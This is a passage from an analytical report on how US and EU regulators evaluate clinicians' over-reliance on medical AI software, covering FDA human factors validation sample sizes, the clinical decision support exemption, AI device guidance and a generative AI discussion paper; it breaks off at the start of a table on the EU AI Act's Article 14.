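Formative evaluation is also the best time to compare designs. If two versions of the worklist lead to different rates of over-reliance, the manufacturer needs to know before it chooses one. A problem found during validation takes more work to fix, because any fix then requires another validation test.

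### What 15 participants can show

Human factors validation, which the IEC calls summative evaluation, is the final test. Participants have to represent the real users, perform all the critical tasks and work with the final design in realistic conditions. Their training should resemble what real users will receive, and some time should pass before the test so that they can forget some of it. The FDA does not allow participants to think aloud at this stage because people do not normally work that way.

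The 2016 guidance recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so testing the bleed software would require at least 15 radiologists and 15 emergency doctors. Research Collective lists three changes in the August 2026 revision: updated definitions, a revised documentation section and the removal of a sample report outline. None concerns the number of participants, so the minimum of 15 presumably still applies.

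To support this number, the FDA cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used a piece of software. Groups of 15 drawn from them found 97% of the known problems on average, and no group found less than 90%. The FDA cautions that the calculations behind such figures assume every user is equally likely to encounter a problem, which is not true in practice.

If a share *r* of users would make a particular error, and each participant has one opportunity to make it, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is

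1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁵

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once among 15 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 30% | More than 99% |

Over-reliance was common in most of the experiments on clinicians, so 15 participants should be enough to reveal it, provided that they see some wrong outputs. But even if none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could be as high as about 18%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing no errors.

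Fifteen participants are far too few to show that a control has reduced over-reliance. Suppose a new worklist lowers the share of radiologists who accept a false negative from 30% to 20%. With 15 radiologists testing each version, the expected number of errors falls from 4.5 to 3. In about one in three such tests, the radiologists using the new worklist would make at least as many errors as those using the old one.

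To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, the manufacturer needs about

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 290

independent judgements for each version. It also needs to check that radiologists are not rejecting more true flags. Detecting a fall in acceptance from 95% to 90% takes about 430 judgements for each version.

Fifteen radiologists could produce 300 judgements by reading 20 false negatives each, but judgements from the same person are not independent. If each person makes *m* judgements and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 judgements each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the manufacturer needs about 840 judgements from 42 radiologists for each version. Fewer could be enough if the same radiologists tested both versions, but they would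 need several weeks between sessions to forget the scans.

The FDA intends validation to find the part of the interface that caused an error, so that the manufacturer can fix it, rather than to measure error rates. This works well for a confusing button, because a good redesign can eliminate the error and a small retest can confirm that it is gone. Controls on reliance usually only change how often an error happens, and may make the opposite error more common. Unless the manufacturer runs a larger experiment alongside the validation test, it will not know whether the control worked.

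The FDA also expects the manufacturer to interview participants about every error and look for its cause. A radiologist who overlooked a bleed may be unable to explain why, since people often don't notice their own errors. The interviewer could show the scan again and ask whether the radiologist saw the bleed and discounted it, or never saw it. Even an honest answer may be wrong, so eye-tracking would be a useful check.

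Any realistic test that includes false negatives will probably produce some serious errors. The manufacturer must then improve the design, or show that further improvement is impractical and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. In one of the FDA's examples of acceptable risk, people skip disinfecting a finger before a blood test because "that's just not how I do it". A manufacturer would have a weak case for treating over-reliance as a similar habit that no interface could change, because the bleed software itself creates the habit of trusting an unflagged scan.

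### Planting AI errors in the test

The software misses a bleed on only 1% of scans, so if each participant reads 60 scans chosen at random, more than half of the participants will never see a false negative. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider rare tasks carefully and include them in testing according to how severe the harm could be, which is a good argument for deliberately including errors in the test.

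A manufacturer could build the session like this:

1. It takes bleeds that the software really missed in earlier accuracy testing and that experts can see on the scan.
2. It places three of them among 60 scans, towards the end, after participants have seen mostly correct results. It also places true flags after a run of false ones.
3. It reproduces the normal worklist, with interruptions and a realistic workload.
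4. A second group reads the same 60 scans without the software, to show how many of the bleeds radiologists would overlook anyway.
5. Afterwards, the interviewer asks whether participants suspected that the test contained errors, before discussing any particular scan.

With 15 participants, this gives 45 judgements on false negatives. If radiologists overlook 30% of the false negatives, the true rate could be from about 17% to 43%, and the range is wider if the judgements are correlated. The test can show that over-reliance is a problem, and comparing the results with the unaided group can give a rough idea of how much the software contributes to it.

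The main objection is that participants become suspicious because they expect planted errors, as may also happen in the reliance experiments. Even three false negatives in 60 scans is five times the natural rate. The test will therefore tend to underestimate how often radiologists accept false negatives, and could overestimate how often they dismiss true flags. Kaye and Crowley likewise expected studies of use to reveal fewer hazards than real use does.

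Conversely, participants may assume that nothing they are given in the test is faulty. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a participant fails to check the expiry date on a component because they did not expect the test to include an expired one. The FDA classes this as a "test artifact", an error caused by unrealistic test conditions, and does not call for a redesign. A radiologist who overlooked an unflagged bleed could also say that they assumed the manufacturer had supplied working software. But radiologists make the same assumption at work, so the manufacturer should not dismiss the error as an artifact. The FDA warns that if many errors in a test are explained as artifacts, the test may have to be repeated in more realistic conditions.

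The manufacturer can reduce participants' suspicion by telling them that the software misses some bleeds, as every user will read in the product's instructions, without saying that the session includes any missed bleeds. It can also send the FDA a draft of its test plan in advance and ask whether the planted errors are acceptable.

A single session is still too short to show how reliance develops. Strigini and Gadala point out that people adapt to automation and may come to depend completely on a very reliable alarm. A radiologist who has used the bleed software for an afternoon has not seen the months of correct results that could lead them to spend less time searching each scan. The manufacturer could make the test more realistic by recruiting radiologists who already use similar software and testing them separately from newcomers.

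## Which clinical software the FDA reviews, and the test of independent review

The FDA expects human factors work only for products that are legally medical devices. Software that proposes a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient usually qualifies. In 2016, however, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The exemption depends partly on whether the clinician can check a recommendation independently.

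### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under the statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, software is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
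3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when making a decision about an individual patient.

The first criterion keeps most imaging AI under FDA regulation. Software that marks aneurysms, tumours or brain bleeds analyses a medical image, so it is a device however well it explains its marks. Finished results, however, count as medical information under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exemption. A potassium level in a patient's record is one example, though software that calculates the level from the test's electrical response is a device. A radiologist's written report and a summary of what detection software marked are also medical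 information. An exempt tool could therefore base a recommendation on a false mark, and a clinician who reviewed that basis might see only the report, not the scan.

Software can meet the fourth criterion even if most clinicians accept its recommendations without checking them, as long as the manufacturer intends clinicians to use their own judgement and gives them the means to do so. The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patient data it uses, how its developers built and validated the algorithm, and whether any of the patient's data are missing.

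Two of the FDA's examples show how the information a product gives the clinician can determine whether it is a device. Both products search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, and both should leave the clinician time to assess the studies. The product that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The product that ranks depression treatments is a device because it neither provides the full reports nor identifies the best matches.

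But suppose the cancer ranking draws on 12 studies, and an oncologist needs two minutes to assess each summary. Checking the ranking would then take 24 minutes. An oncologist who skips the check relies on the software as much as a psychiatrist who has nothing to check.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under regulation, but only after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor is whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of a recommendation, which reflects actual practice more closely than the manufacturer's intention does.

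### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers use it to judge whether they can sell software without FDA review. The agency issued its first final version in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions criterion by criterion. The table also draws on Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). All three analyses come from law firms that advise health technology companies.

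| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | No general rule; the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some of the scores it gives as examples |
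| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails criterion 3 | Software fails mainly under criterion 4, so it is still a device |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Plain-language account of inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Similar list, but a summary of the general approach may replace an account of the logic |

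In 2022 the FDA considered automation bias under the third criterion. It reasoned that the bias is more likely when software gives a single answer than when it offers a list, so software that gives a single answer directs clinicians' judgement instead of supporting it.

In 2026 the agency tied automation bias to independent review instead. It now considers the "level of software automation" and the "time-critical nature of the HCP's [health care professional's] decision making". In an urgent case, according to the FDA, "an HCP is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the move changes little for urgent tools, because software that fails any one criterion is a device. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion.

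The new policy on single recommendations has more practical effect. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Because such software is still legally a device, the agency could resume enforcement without a change in the law.

The FDA does not explain how to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software may get this wrong. If the software recommends one antibiotic when the patient needs another, the clinician sees only that recommendation and no sign that an alternative exists.

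*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, another law firm, objects that the FDA still cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper to support its concern about automation bias. Later experiments, in which radiologists, pathologists and other physicians followed wrong output, support that concern much better. The evidence for the FDA's earlier preference for lists is weaker. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a ranked list than when it appeared alone.

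The FDA now warns against "information overload", and the lighter disclosure could make checking more worthwhile because a shorter explanation takes less time to check. But a shorter explanation might also leave out the detail that would reveal an error, such as a rule that treats former smokers as people who have never smoked.

### Three tools under the criteria

One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP (a blood test used to assess heart failure). The table compares a version that predicts long-term risk with one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and with a hypothetical language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a diagnosis with citations.

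| Criterion | Long-term cardiovascular risk | Cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Diagnosis with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it if the model reads only text |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it | Probably meets it |
| 3. Supports a decision | May fail, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Fails | A list probably meets it; a single diagnosis may not |
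| 4. Independent review | Meets it with adequate disclosure | Fails | Uncertain |
| Likely outcome | No FDA review | FDA review | Uncertain |

A doctor independently reviewing the long-term score can notice that the record wrongly lists a heavy smoker as a non-smoker, but can't easily tell whether the algorithm gives smoking the right weight. The software would need FDA review if it added genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction to its inputs.

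Changing the prediction period to 24 hours also makes review necessary, but Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear where the line falls between a 24-hour prediction and a long-term one. The FDA also treats software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but does not specify a period.

The prediction period is an imperfect guide to how much time a clinician has to check the prediction. A hospital doctor might have ten minutes to look into a 24-hour warning, while a family doctor might discuss a ten-year risk in the last minute of an appointment.

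Commentators disagree about how the revision affects hospital tools. *Analysis of Devices Authorized by the FDA for Clinical Decision Support* took the earlier guidance to mean that the FDA would regulate most tools for critical illness. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, suggests that under the 2026 version even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may escape regulation. Covington considers the FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions unchanged. Covington's reading fits the FDA's examples better, because the FDA classifies software as a device if it detects sepsis or stroke from patient records and alerts a clinician.

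The language model is the hardest case, because the FDA does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. If the model offers several possible diagnoses based on typed notes, it could plausibly meet the first three criteria, but it fails the first if it also interprets a scan. If it gives only one diagnosis, its manufacturer would have to argue that no other was clinically appropriate, which is difficult for a tool that accepts almost any case.

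Even with the citations, a clinician may be unable to review the basis of the diagnosis, because the model may have reached its answer through patterns in its training data and then found articles that fit. A clinician who reads those articles can check whether the diagnosis is plausible, but not how the model arrived at it. That check could still catch errors, although in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, apparent support from sources persuaded physicians to accept wrong answers.

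The intended use is uncertain too. A manufacturer may intend the chatbot for routine appointments, but an emergency doctor can use it for a patient who has just collapsed. If the manufacturer promotes it for emergencies, the chatbot will probably fail the fourth criterion.

The FDA's closest example is a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. According to Covington, the FDA may choose not to enforce device rules for this tool if a clinician stays involved, the software does not analyse the scan itself, and the recommendation is based on "well-understood and accepted sources". Articles in medical journals fit that description better than a language model's training data does.

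### Whether clinicians' checks can replace FDA review

Supporters of the 2026 revision argue that the earlier guidance required costly review of tools that posed little risk. Marty Makary, who announced the change as FDA commissioner, said it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Opponents of the 2022 version included the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, which petitioned the FDA to withdraw it, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

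One complaint was that, to avoid regulation, developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Adding poor options would be unlikely to make a tool safer. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb also worried that developers would deliberately limit what their generative AI could do. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the revision as a partial relaxation in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, and notes that exempt software must still support professional judgement and allow independent review.

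Critics doubt that clinicians will carry out that review. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect many generative diagnostic tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before. They say that humans check AI output "at least in theory". They argue that explainable output is not enough, and that researchers also need to find out how much information clinicians should receive, when, and in what form.

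Goodman and Morgan also expect AI scribes to start suggesting diagnoses based on conversations that clinicians do not closely remember. A clinician would then have to judge the diagnosis and also check the account of the visit it was based on. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) considers oversight by industry or clinicians alone inadequate, and wants stronger regulation of systems that leave little opportunity for human intervention.

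The experiments support the critics' doubts about checking. Clinicians often miss errors even when they have the information to catch them, and they have less reason to check as software becomes more accurate. A very accurate tool could therefore meet the fourth criterion even if clinicians rarely check its output properly.

It is less clear how much protection FDA review would add. The manufacturer of an exempt tool does not have to give the FDA a use-related risk analysis or a human factors validation test. But a validation test with only correct outputs would not reveal over-reliance. Other evidence for devices is also often limited. Michael Craige reports in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices.

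A separate federal transparency rule applies to some exempt tools. It covers predictive AI supplied through certified electronic health records, whether or not the FDA regulates it, and requires developers to disclose 31 facts about each tool, such as its training data and external validation. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove this requirement. By August the comment period had closed, but the rule was not final.

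Craige argues that these disclosures were mainly for hospital purchasing and quality committees, which have time that individual clinicians lack. A committee that spends 20 hours assessing a tool used in 100,000 consultations spends less than a second per consultation. It can check whether developers tested the tool on similar patients, but it can't notice that a particular recommendation is wrong. The patient-safety organisation ECRI also told Congress that transparency is vital to prevent automation bias, according to HIT Consultant's *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency for Digital Health* (2026).

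Enforcement affects how much these boundaries matter. Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap* that health systems know some of the decision support they use falls under FDA oversight, but that ambiguous rules and light enforcement allow existing practice to continue. They propose public disclosure of decision support software, which could help outsiders see which products manufacturers have treated as exempt.

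## What the FDA asks manufacturers to show about users

When clinical software needs FDA review, the manufacturer must decide how much of its human factors work to include in the application. The FDA finalised its advice on this decision in May 2026. It has also published a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which deals more directly with what users understand, and a discussion paper on generative AI.

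### Four decisions and three categories

The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) covers applications that the agency receives from 1 August 2026. The manufacturer works through up to four decision points:

- **A: Is this a change to an existing device?** The manufacturer can also answer yes for a new product if it has much the same interface as one of the company's own earlier products and reuses that product's human factors data. If the answer is no, the manufacturer goes straight to C.
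- **B: Does the change affect the user interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling?** If not, the application is in Category 1.
- **C: Are there critical tasks?** For a modified device, the question is whether the change adds a critical task or affects an existing one. If not, the application is in Category 2.
- **D: Should the application include validation data?** The manufacturer considers how safely people have used similar interfaces, how complex this one is, and whether existing risk controls are adequate. A no leads to Category 2 and a yes to Category 3.

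Fiala and Maiorana list what each category requires:

| Category | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion about whether the design suits its users, and a brief summary of the human factors evaluation |
| 2 | The same, plus descriptions of the users, uses, settings, training and interface; known use problems; and the reasons for leaving out validation data |
| 3 | A full report, which adds the early evaluations, the use-related risk analysis, the critical tasks and the validation test |

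The hypothetical bleed software is a new product, so its manufacturer would go from step A to step C. Both tasks in its risk analysis are critical, so the category would depend on step D.

The categories determine what the manufacturer sends to the FDA, not how it develops the product. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device. But they also said the FDA does not automatically require human factors work for any particular type of device. Manufacturers decide when a validation test is necessary, following their own procedures under the quality-system rules. A company that wrongly decides against a test may therefore have no test results to submit or keep on file. The FDA recommends keeping human factors records whether or not the company submits them, and its inspectors can generally ask to see the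 records the rules require.

### What decision point D changed

The 2022 draft of the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* had no point D. A new device went into Category 3 if it had any critical task, as did a modified device if the change affected one. However, the draft's text allowed a manufacturer to explain why it had no new test data if a change affected a critical task but the existing risk controls were still acceptable. The final version makes this a separate decision and extends it to new devices.

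*FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) links the addition to a concern that the draft would have required human factors data in more applications. One FDA example shows why that could be wasteful. A company wants to sell a new single-use blood lancet with a blade that retracts automatically. Some tasks in using it are critical, but the interface is simple and people have used similar lancets for years. The draft's flowchart would have put the lancet in Category 3, while the final one puts it in Category 2.

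The same reasoning is less convincing for detection software. Lenz quotes the guidance as describing complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring, maintenance and the number of steps. The bleed software shows a red flag and marks a spot, so it would count as simple. But deciding how far to trust the flag, or its absence, is difficult, and a radiologist can get that wrong without touching the controls.

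Its manufacturer could argue that Category 2 is enough because the interface is simple and hospitals have used similar products for years. An FDA reviewer would then see no validation test. The best counterargument is that Fiala and Maiorana expect applications to need validation data if the type of device has known use errors, and that users of similar software missed cancers in the mammography experiments.

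Incident reports would be a poor guide to that history. When a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the software didn't flag, it looks like an ordinary misreading, and few people would think to report it as a device problem. A lack of reports might only mean that nobody noticed the software's part in such errors.

Maiorana said the FDA deliberately left "complex" undefined, partly because AI and other technologies keep changing what it means. This lets reviewers treat the bleed software as complex but doesn't require them to.

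Commentators disagree about whether point D will reduce testing. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, writes that point D formalises a route her consultancy had already used successfully many times. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to keep asking for test results, and notes that the electronic application form now requires every applicant to choose a category. Every reviewer will therefore see human factors information, so more companies may run a validation test.

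### A better algorithm behind the same screen

The FDA illustrates Category 1 with software that marks suspected polyps and other lesions on the video during a colonoscopy. The manufacturer improves the algorithm's lesion detection but does not change the screen, training or labelling. The answer at point B is therefore no, and the application needs only a conclusion and a brief summary. The FDA's sample text is two paragraphs long and contains no new human factors test data.

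However, users respond to a device's errors as well as its screen, and a better algorithm can make different errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 polyps, 800 are raised and 200 are flat, and the flat ones are harder to see. Suppose also that endoscopists act on every correct mark, and that they notice 75% of the raised polyps the software leaves unmarked but only 30% of the flat ones.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
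|---|---|---|
| Raised polyps marked | 720 of 800 | 780 of 800 |
| Flat polyps marked | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| **All polyps marked** | **860** | **880** |
| Raised polyps that nobody finds | 20 | 5 |
| Flat polyps that nobody finds | 42 | 70 |
| **All polyps that nobody finds** | **62** | **75** |

The new algorithm marks 20 more polyps, yet 13 more go undetected, because it now misses more of the polyps that endoscopists are worst at finding unaided. This happens even if endoscopists search exactly as before. In practice, those who had learned to trust the old version with flat polyps would get no on-screen warning that they should now search more carefully.

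The FDA's approach makes more sense if the algorithm improves on every type of polyp. Suppose the software now marks 950 of the 1,000 polyps instead of 900, and endoscopists still find 60% of the unmarked ones. The number missed falls from 40 to 20. Endoscopists might search less because the software is better, but their detection of unmarked polyps would have to fall from 60% to below 20% before the update did any harm. That would be a larger fall than Taib and colleagues measured between reading without software and reading with it (71% to 39%).

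With only 15 participants, a new human factors test would also be poor at detecting a modest change in reliance. Requiring one for every update could delay improvements that help patients while producing little useful evidence.

The FDA also gets evidence from clinical testing. The FDA (2023) put colonoscopy detection software in class II and set conditions known as special controls. According to *21 CFR 876.1520*, a page on the regulation by the consultancy Innolitics, these include clinical performance testing under the expected conditions of use, and labelling with warnings "to avoid overreliance on the device". Warnings have done little in the experiments, but clinical testing can be much more informative. Innolitics describes a randomised trial of one of these products at 12 US centres, which compared 509 patients whose doctors used the software with 522 whose doctors did not. Like the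 MASAI screening trial's results, these results include the average effect of any over-reliance.

By contrast, usability testing can provide very little evidence about reliance. For another of these products, Innolitics reports average user ratings between 3.87 and 4.73, no usability errors and no changes to the colonoscopy workflow. Those results don't show whether doctors overlooked more of the polyps that the product didn't mark.

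The weak point in the FDA's example is the assumption that the labelling stays the same. The special controls require the labelling to summarise how the software performs on its own. A noticeably better algorithm would normally change those results, so the answer at point B would be yes. The 2022 draft also counts each component's "logic of operation" as part of the user interface, which could include the rule for when a mark appears. Many real updates could therefore go on to point C, where the manufacturer must consider whether the change affects a critical task.

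To check whether its update is as harmless as the one in the example, a manufacturer could run the old and new versions on the same stored videos and list the polyps that only the old version marked. If there are few of them and they follow no pattern, a brief summary is reasonable. If most are flat, the manufacturer needs to change the labelling to tell users.

### Information that users can misunderstand

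The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on applications for AI-enabled devices. It treats missing, unclear or misunderstood information as a risk that the manufacturer should assess and control. For example, users may not know that an algorithm performs worse on one subtype of a disease, or may be unable to tell when it isn't working as expected. The risk assessment should cover "knowledge tasks", such as interpreting a result, as well as physical actions.

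The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain in the labelling what the output means, how much the device automates, how they developed and tested the model, how accurate it is in important groups of patients, and its known limitations. For instance, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor would want to know that when the software suggests that diagnosis.

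Even accurate labelling is easy to misread. A radiologist who reads that the bleed software flags 90% of bleeds might assume that 90% of its flags are correct, when only half are. That share would be even lower in a clinic where bleeds are rarer. The draft's examples of performance measures include the share of positive results that are correct. This figure would help users most if the manufacturer gave it for settings like the user's.

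A device's settings can cause a similar misunderstanding. If a hospital can adjust the alert threshold, the labelling should explain how users can tell which threshold is in use. Otherwise, an administrator could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, and radiologists used to the old setting would not know that the software now misses more bleeds. The FDA also recommends that the application describe how adjustable features, including heatmaps, could affect users' decisions.

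In the draft, the FDA cautions that explanations can also mislead users. The experiments support this, since the heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues tested did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. A manufacturer that lists a heatmap as a control for over-reliance should therefore have evidence that clinicians reject more wrong output with it than without it.

The FDA's main human factors guidance focuses validation on errors that could cause serious harm. The 2025 draft suggests that the same kind of testing can also help to show that a manufacturer has controlled other risks. These could include commission errors that do limited harm to each patient but happen often, such as residents recommending unnecessary follow-up scans in the aneurysm study. A manufacturer might not class accepting a false mark as a critical task, but could still test how often users do it.

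Appendix D deals with this additional usability testing. The draft defines usability partly by whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. For the bleed software, the manufacturer could test each part separately:

1. **Finding the information:** Can a radiologist find out how many bleeds the software misses?
2. **Interpreting it:** Does the radiologist understand that "no bleed flagged" doesn't rule out a bleed?
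3. **Applying it:** Does the radiologist search an unflagged scan thoroughly enough to find a visible bleed?

A short interview is enough to test the first two. To test the third, the manufacturer has to give participants scans with bleeds that the software missed, because a radiologist could answer every interview question correctly and then skim the next unflagged scan. A manufacturer that tests only comprehension could conclude that it has controlled over-reliance when it has only shown that users know about the risk.

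The FDA marked its draft AI guidance "Not for Implementation", so manufacturers can treat it only as a sign of the agency's thinking. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put a final version on the B-list, the lower-priority of two lists of guidance the FDA planned to publish that year. The human factors guidance was on the same list and came out in May, but being listed does not confirm that the FDA has finalised the AI guidance.

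### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with questions for companies, clinicians and the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect. The paper also doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The comment period closed on 19 October.

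The paper sorts generative AI functions by risk along two axes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the first describes what the software does, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act.
- It directs the user towards a particular action.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts autonomously.

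The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though it is also only information. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a company could not lower the risk by adding "talk to your doctor".

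The second axis makes over-reliance part of the risk assessment, but it covers only how bad the result would be, not how likely users are to accept the wrong output. That likelihood also affects how much safer the software is under supervision than when it acts alone. Suppose software proposes 1,000 treatments and 50 are wrong. If it acts alone, all 50 go ahead. If a clinician must approve each treatment and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, 35 go ahead. If the clinician accepts 30%, 15 do. The grid would put the software in the same place in both supervised cases.

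The FDA does consider whether patients can check a device's output. Innolitics reports that software for patients may rank higher on the second axis because patients can't check what it tells them. Evidence suggests that clinicians often don't check either, even when they could. In 2024, an FDA advisory committee recommended that applications for generative AI devices describe how people and the AI will interact and what expertise users need.

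The proposed evaluation has two stages, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to how clinicians earn their credentials. In the first, benchmarking, the manufacturer runs many non-clinical tests on the finished product, not just on the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the software recognises emergencies, expresses appropriate uncertainty and gives consistent answers when the user rephrases a question. It places automation bias under communication.

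A benchmark can detect wording that might encourage automation bias, such as a confident statement about a disputed treatment, but it can't measure how often clinicians accept that statement, because no clinician is making a decision. The comparison with credentials has the same limitation, because an examination tests a doctor working alone, while most clinical AI works with a doctor. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored high alone, but the physicians who used it did not match that score.

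The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use any of five approaches. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour, and they differ greatly in what they could reveal about reliance:

| Approach | Could it reveal over-reliance by clinicians? |
|---|---|
| Testing on records of past patients | No, because nobody acts on the output |
| Shadow deployment, in which the software runs on live cases but its output stays hidden | No, for the same reason |
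| Simulated consultations with actors as patients | Only if a clinician uses the software during the consultation |
| Clinicians' judgements of the output on real cases | Not directly, because the reviewers are there to look for errors |
| Prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial | Yes, if it compares clinicians' decisions with and without the software |

Under the paper's proposal, not every device would need a prospective study, which is reasonable when the consequences of an error are small. But a higher-risk product for clinicians could pass the first two kinds of test without anyone learning whether its users notice its mistakes. A simulated consultation with planted errors would test this more cheaply than a large trial.

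The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to AI companies, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release measures only one frozen version of the software. Reliance is another reason to monitor after release, because users' habits can take months to develop. However, the monitoring methods Innolitics describes all examine the software: repeated benchmarking, expert review of sampled outputs, and checks for drift (gradual changes in inputs or performance). To measure reliance, the monitoring would also have to record what clinicians did with outputs that turned out to be wrong.

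Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative products are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

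In the meantime, generative AI products go through the existing routes. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation but leaves the decisions to a fixed protocol. Many generative AI products depend on a model from another company, which may change it without the device manufacturer's involvement. After such a change, the clinician would see the same screen, but the pattern of errors would be different, as with the updated colonoscopy software. The FDA has asked for suggestions on how manufacturers should detect and respond to these changes, including through contracts with the model's developer.

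## What European and British rules ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The article does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. For now, manufacturers work under the older Medical Device Regulation, which covers use error but does not mention AI.

### Use error in the device regulation

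Under the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must reduce "as far as possible" the risks of use error that come from a device's ergonomic features and the place where people use it. They must also consider users' knowledge, experience, education and training. They must evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and, as in ISO 14971, put safe design first among their risk controls.

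In the hypothetical bleed software, a red flag that is easy to overlook is clearly an ergonomic fault. A radiologist's habit of skimming unflagged scans is harder to classify, although it is foreseeable from the published mammography experiments. Manufacturers generally use IEC 62366-1 to meet these requirements, so it is also unclear in Europe whether accepting a wrong output is a use error.

The annex also requires that reducing a risk not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. A stern warning could break this rule if it led radiologists to search unflagged scans more carefully but also to dismiss more correct flags.

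Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or above, so a notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence before sale. EU law has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that clinicians can review. The notified body can ask for further tests, but the regulation doesn't specify how many users the tests must include or how many wrong outputs those users may accept.

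### The five abilities in Article 14

The AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the bleed software, they would work like this:

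| Ability | When the software flags a healthy scan | When the software misses a bleed |
|---|---|---|
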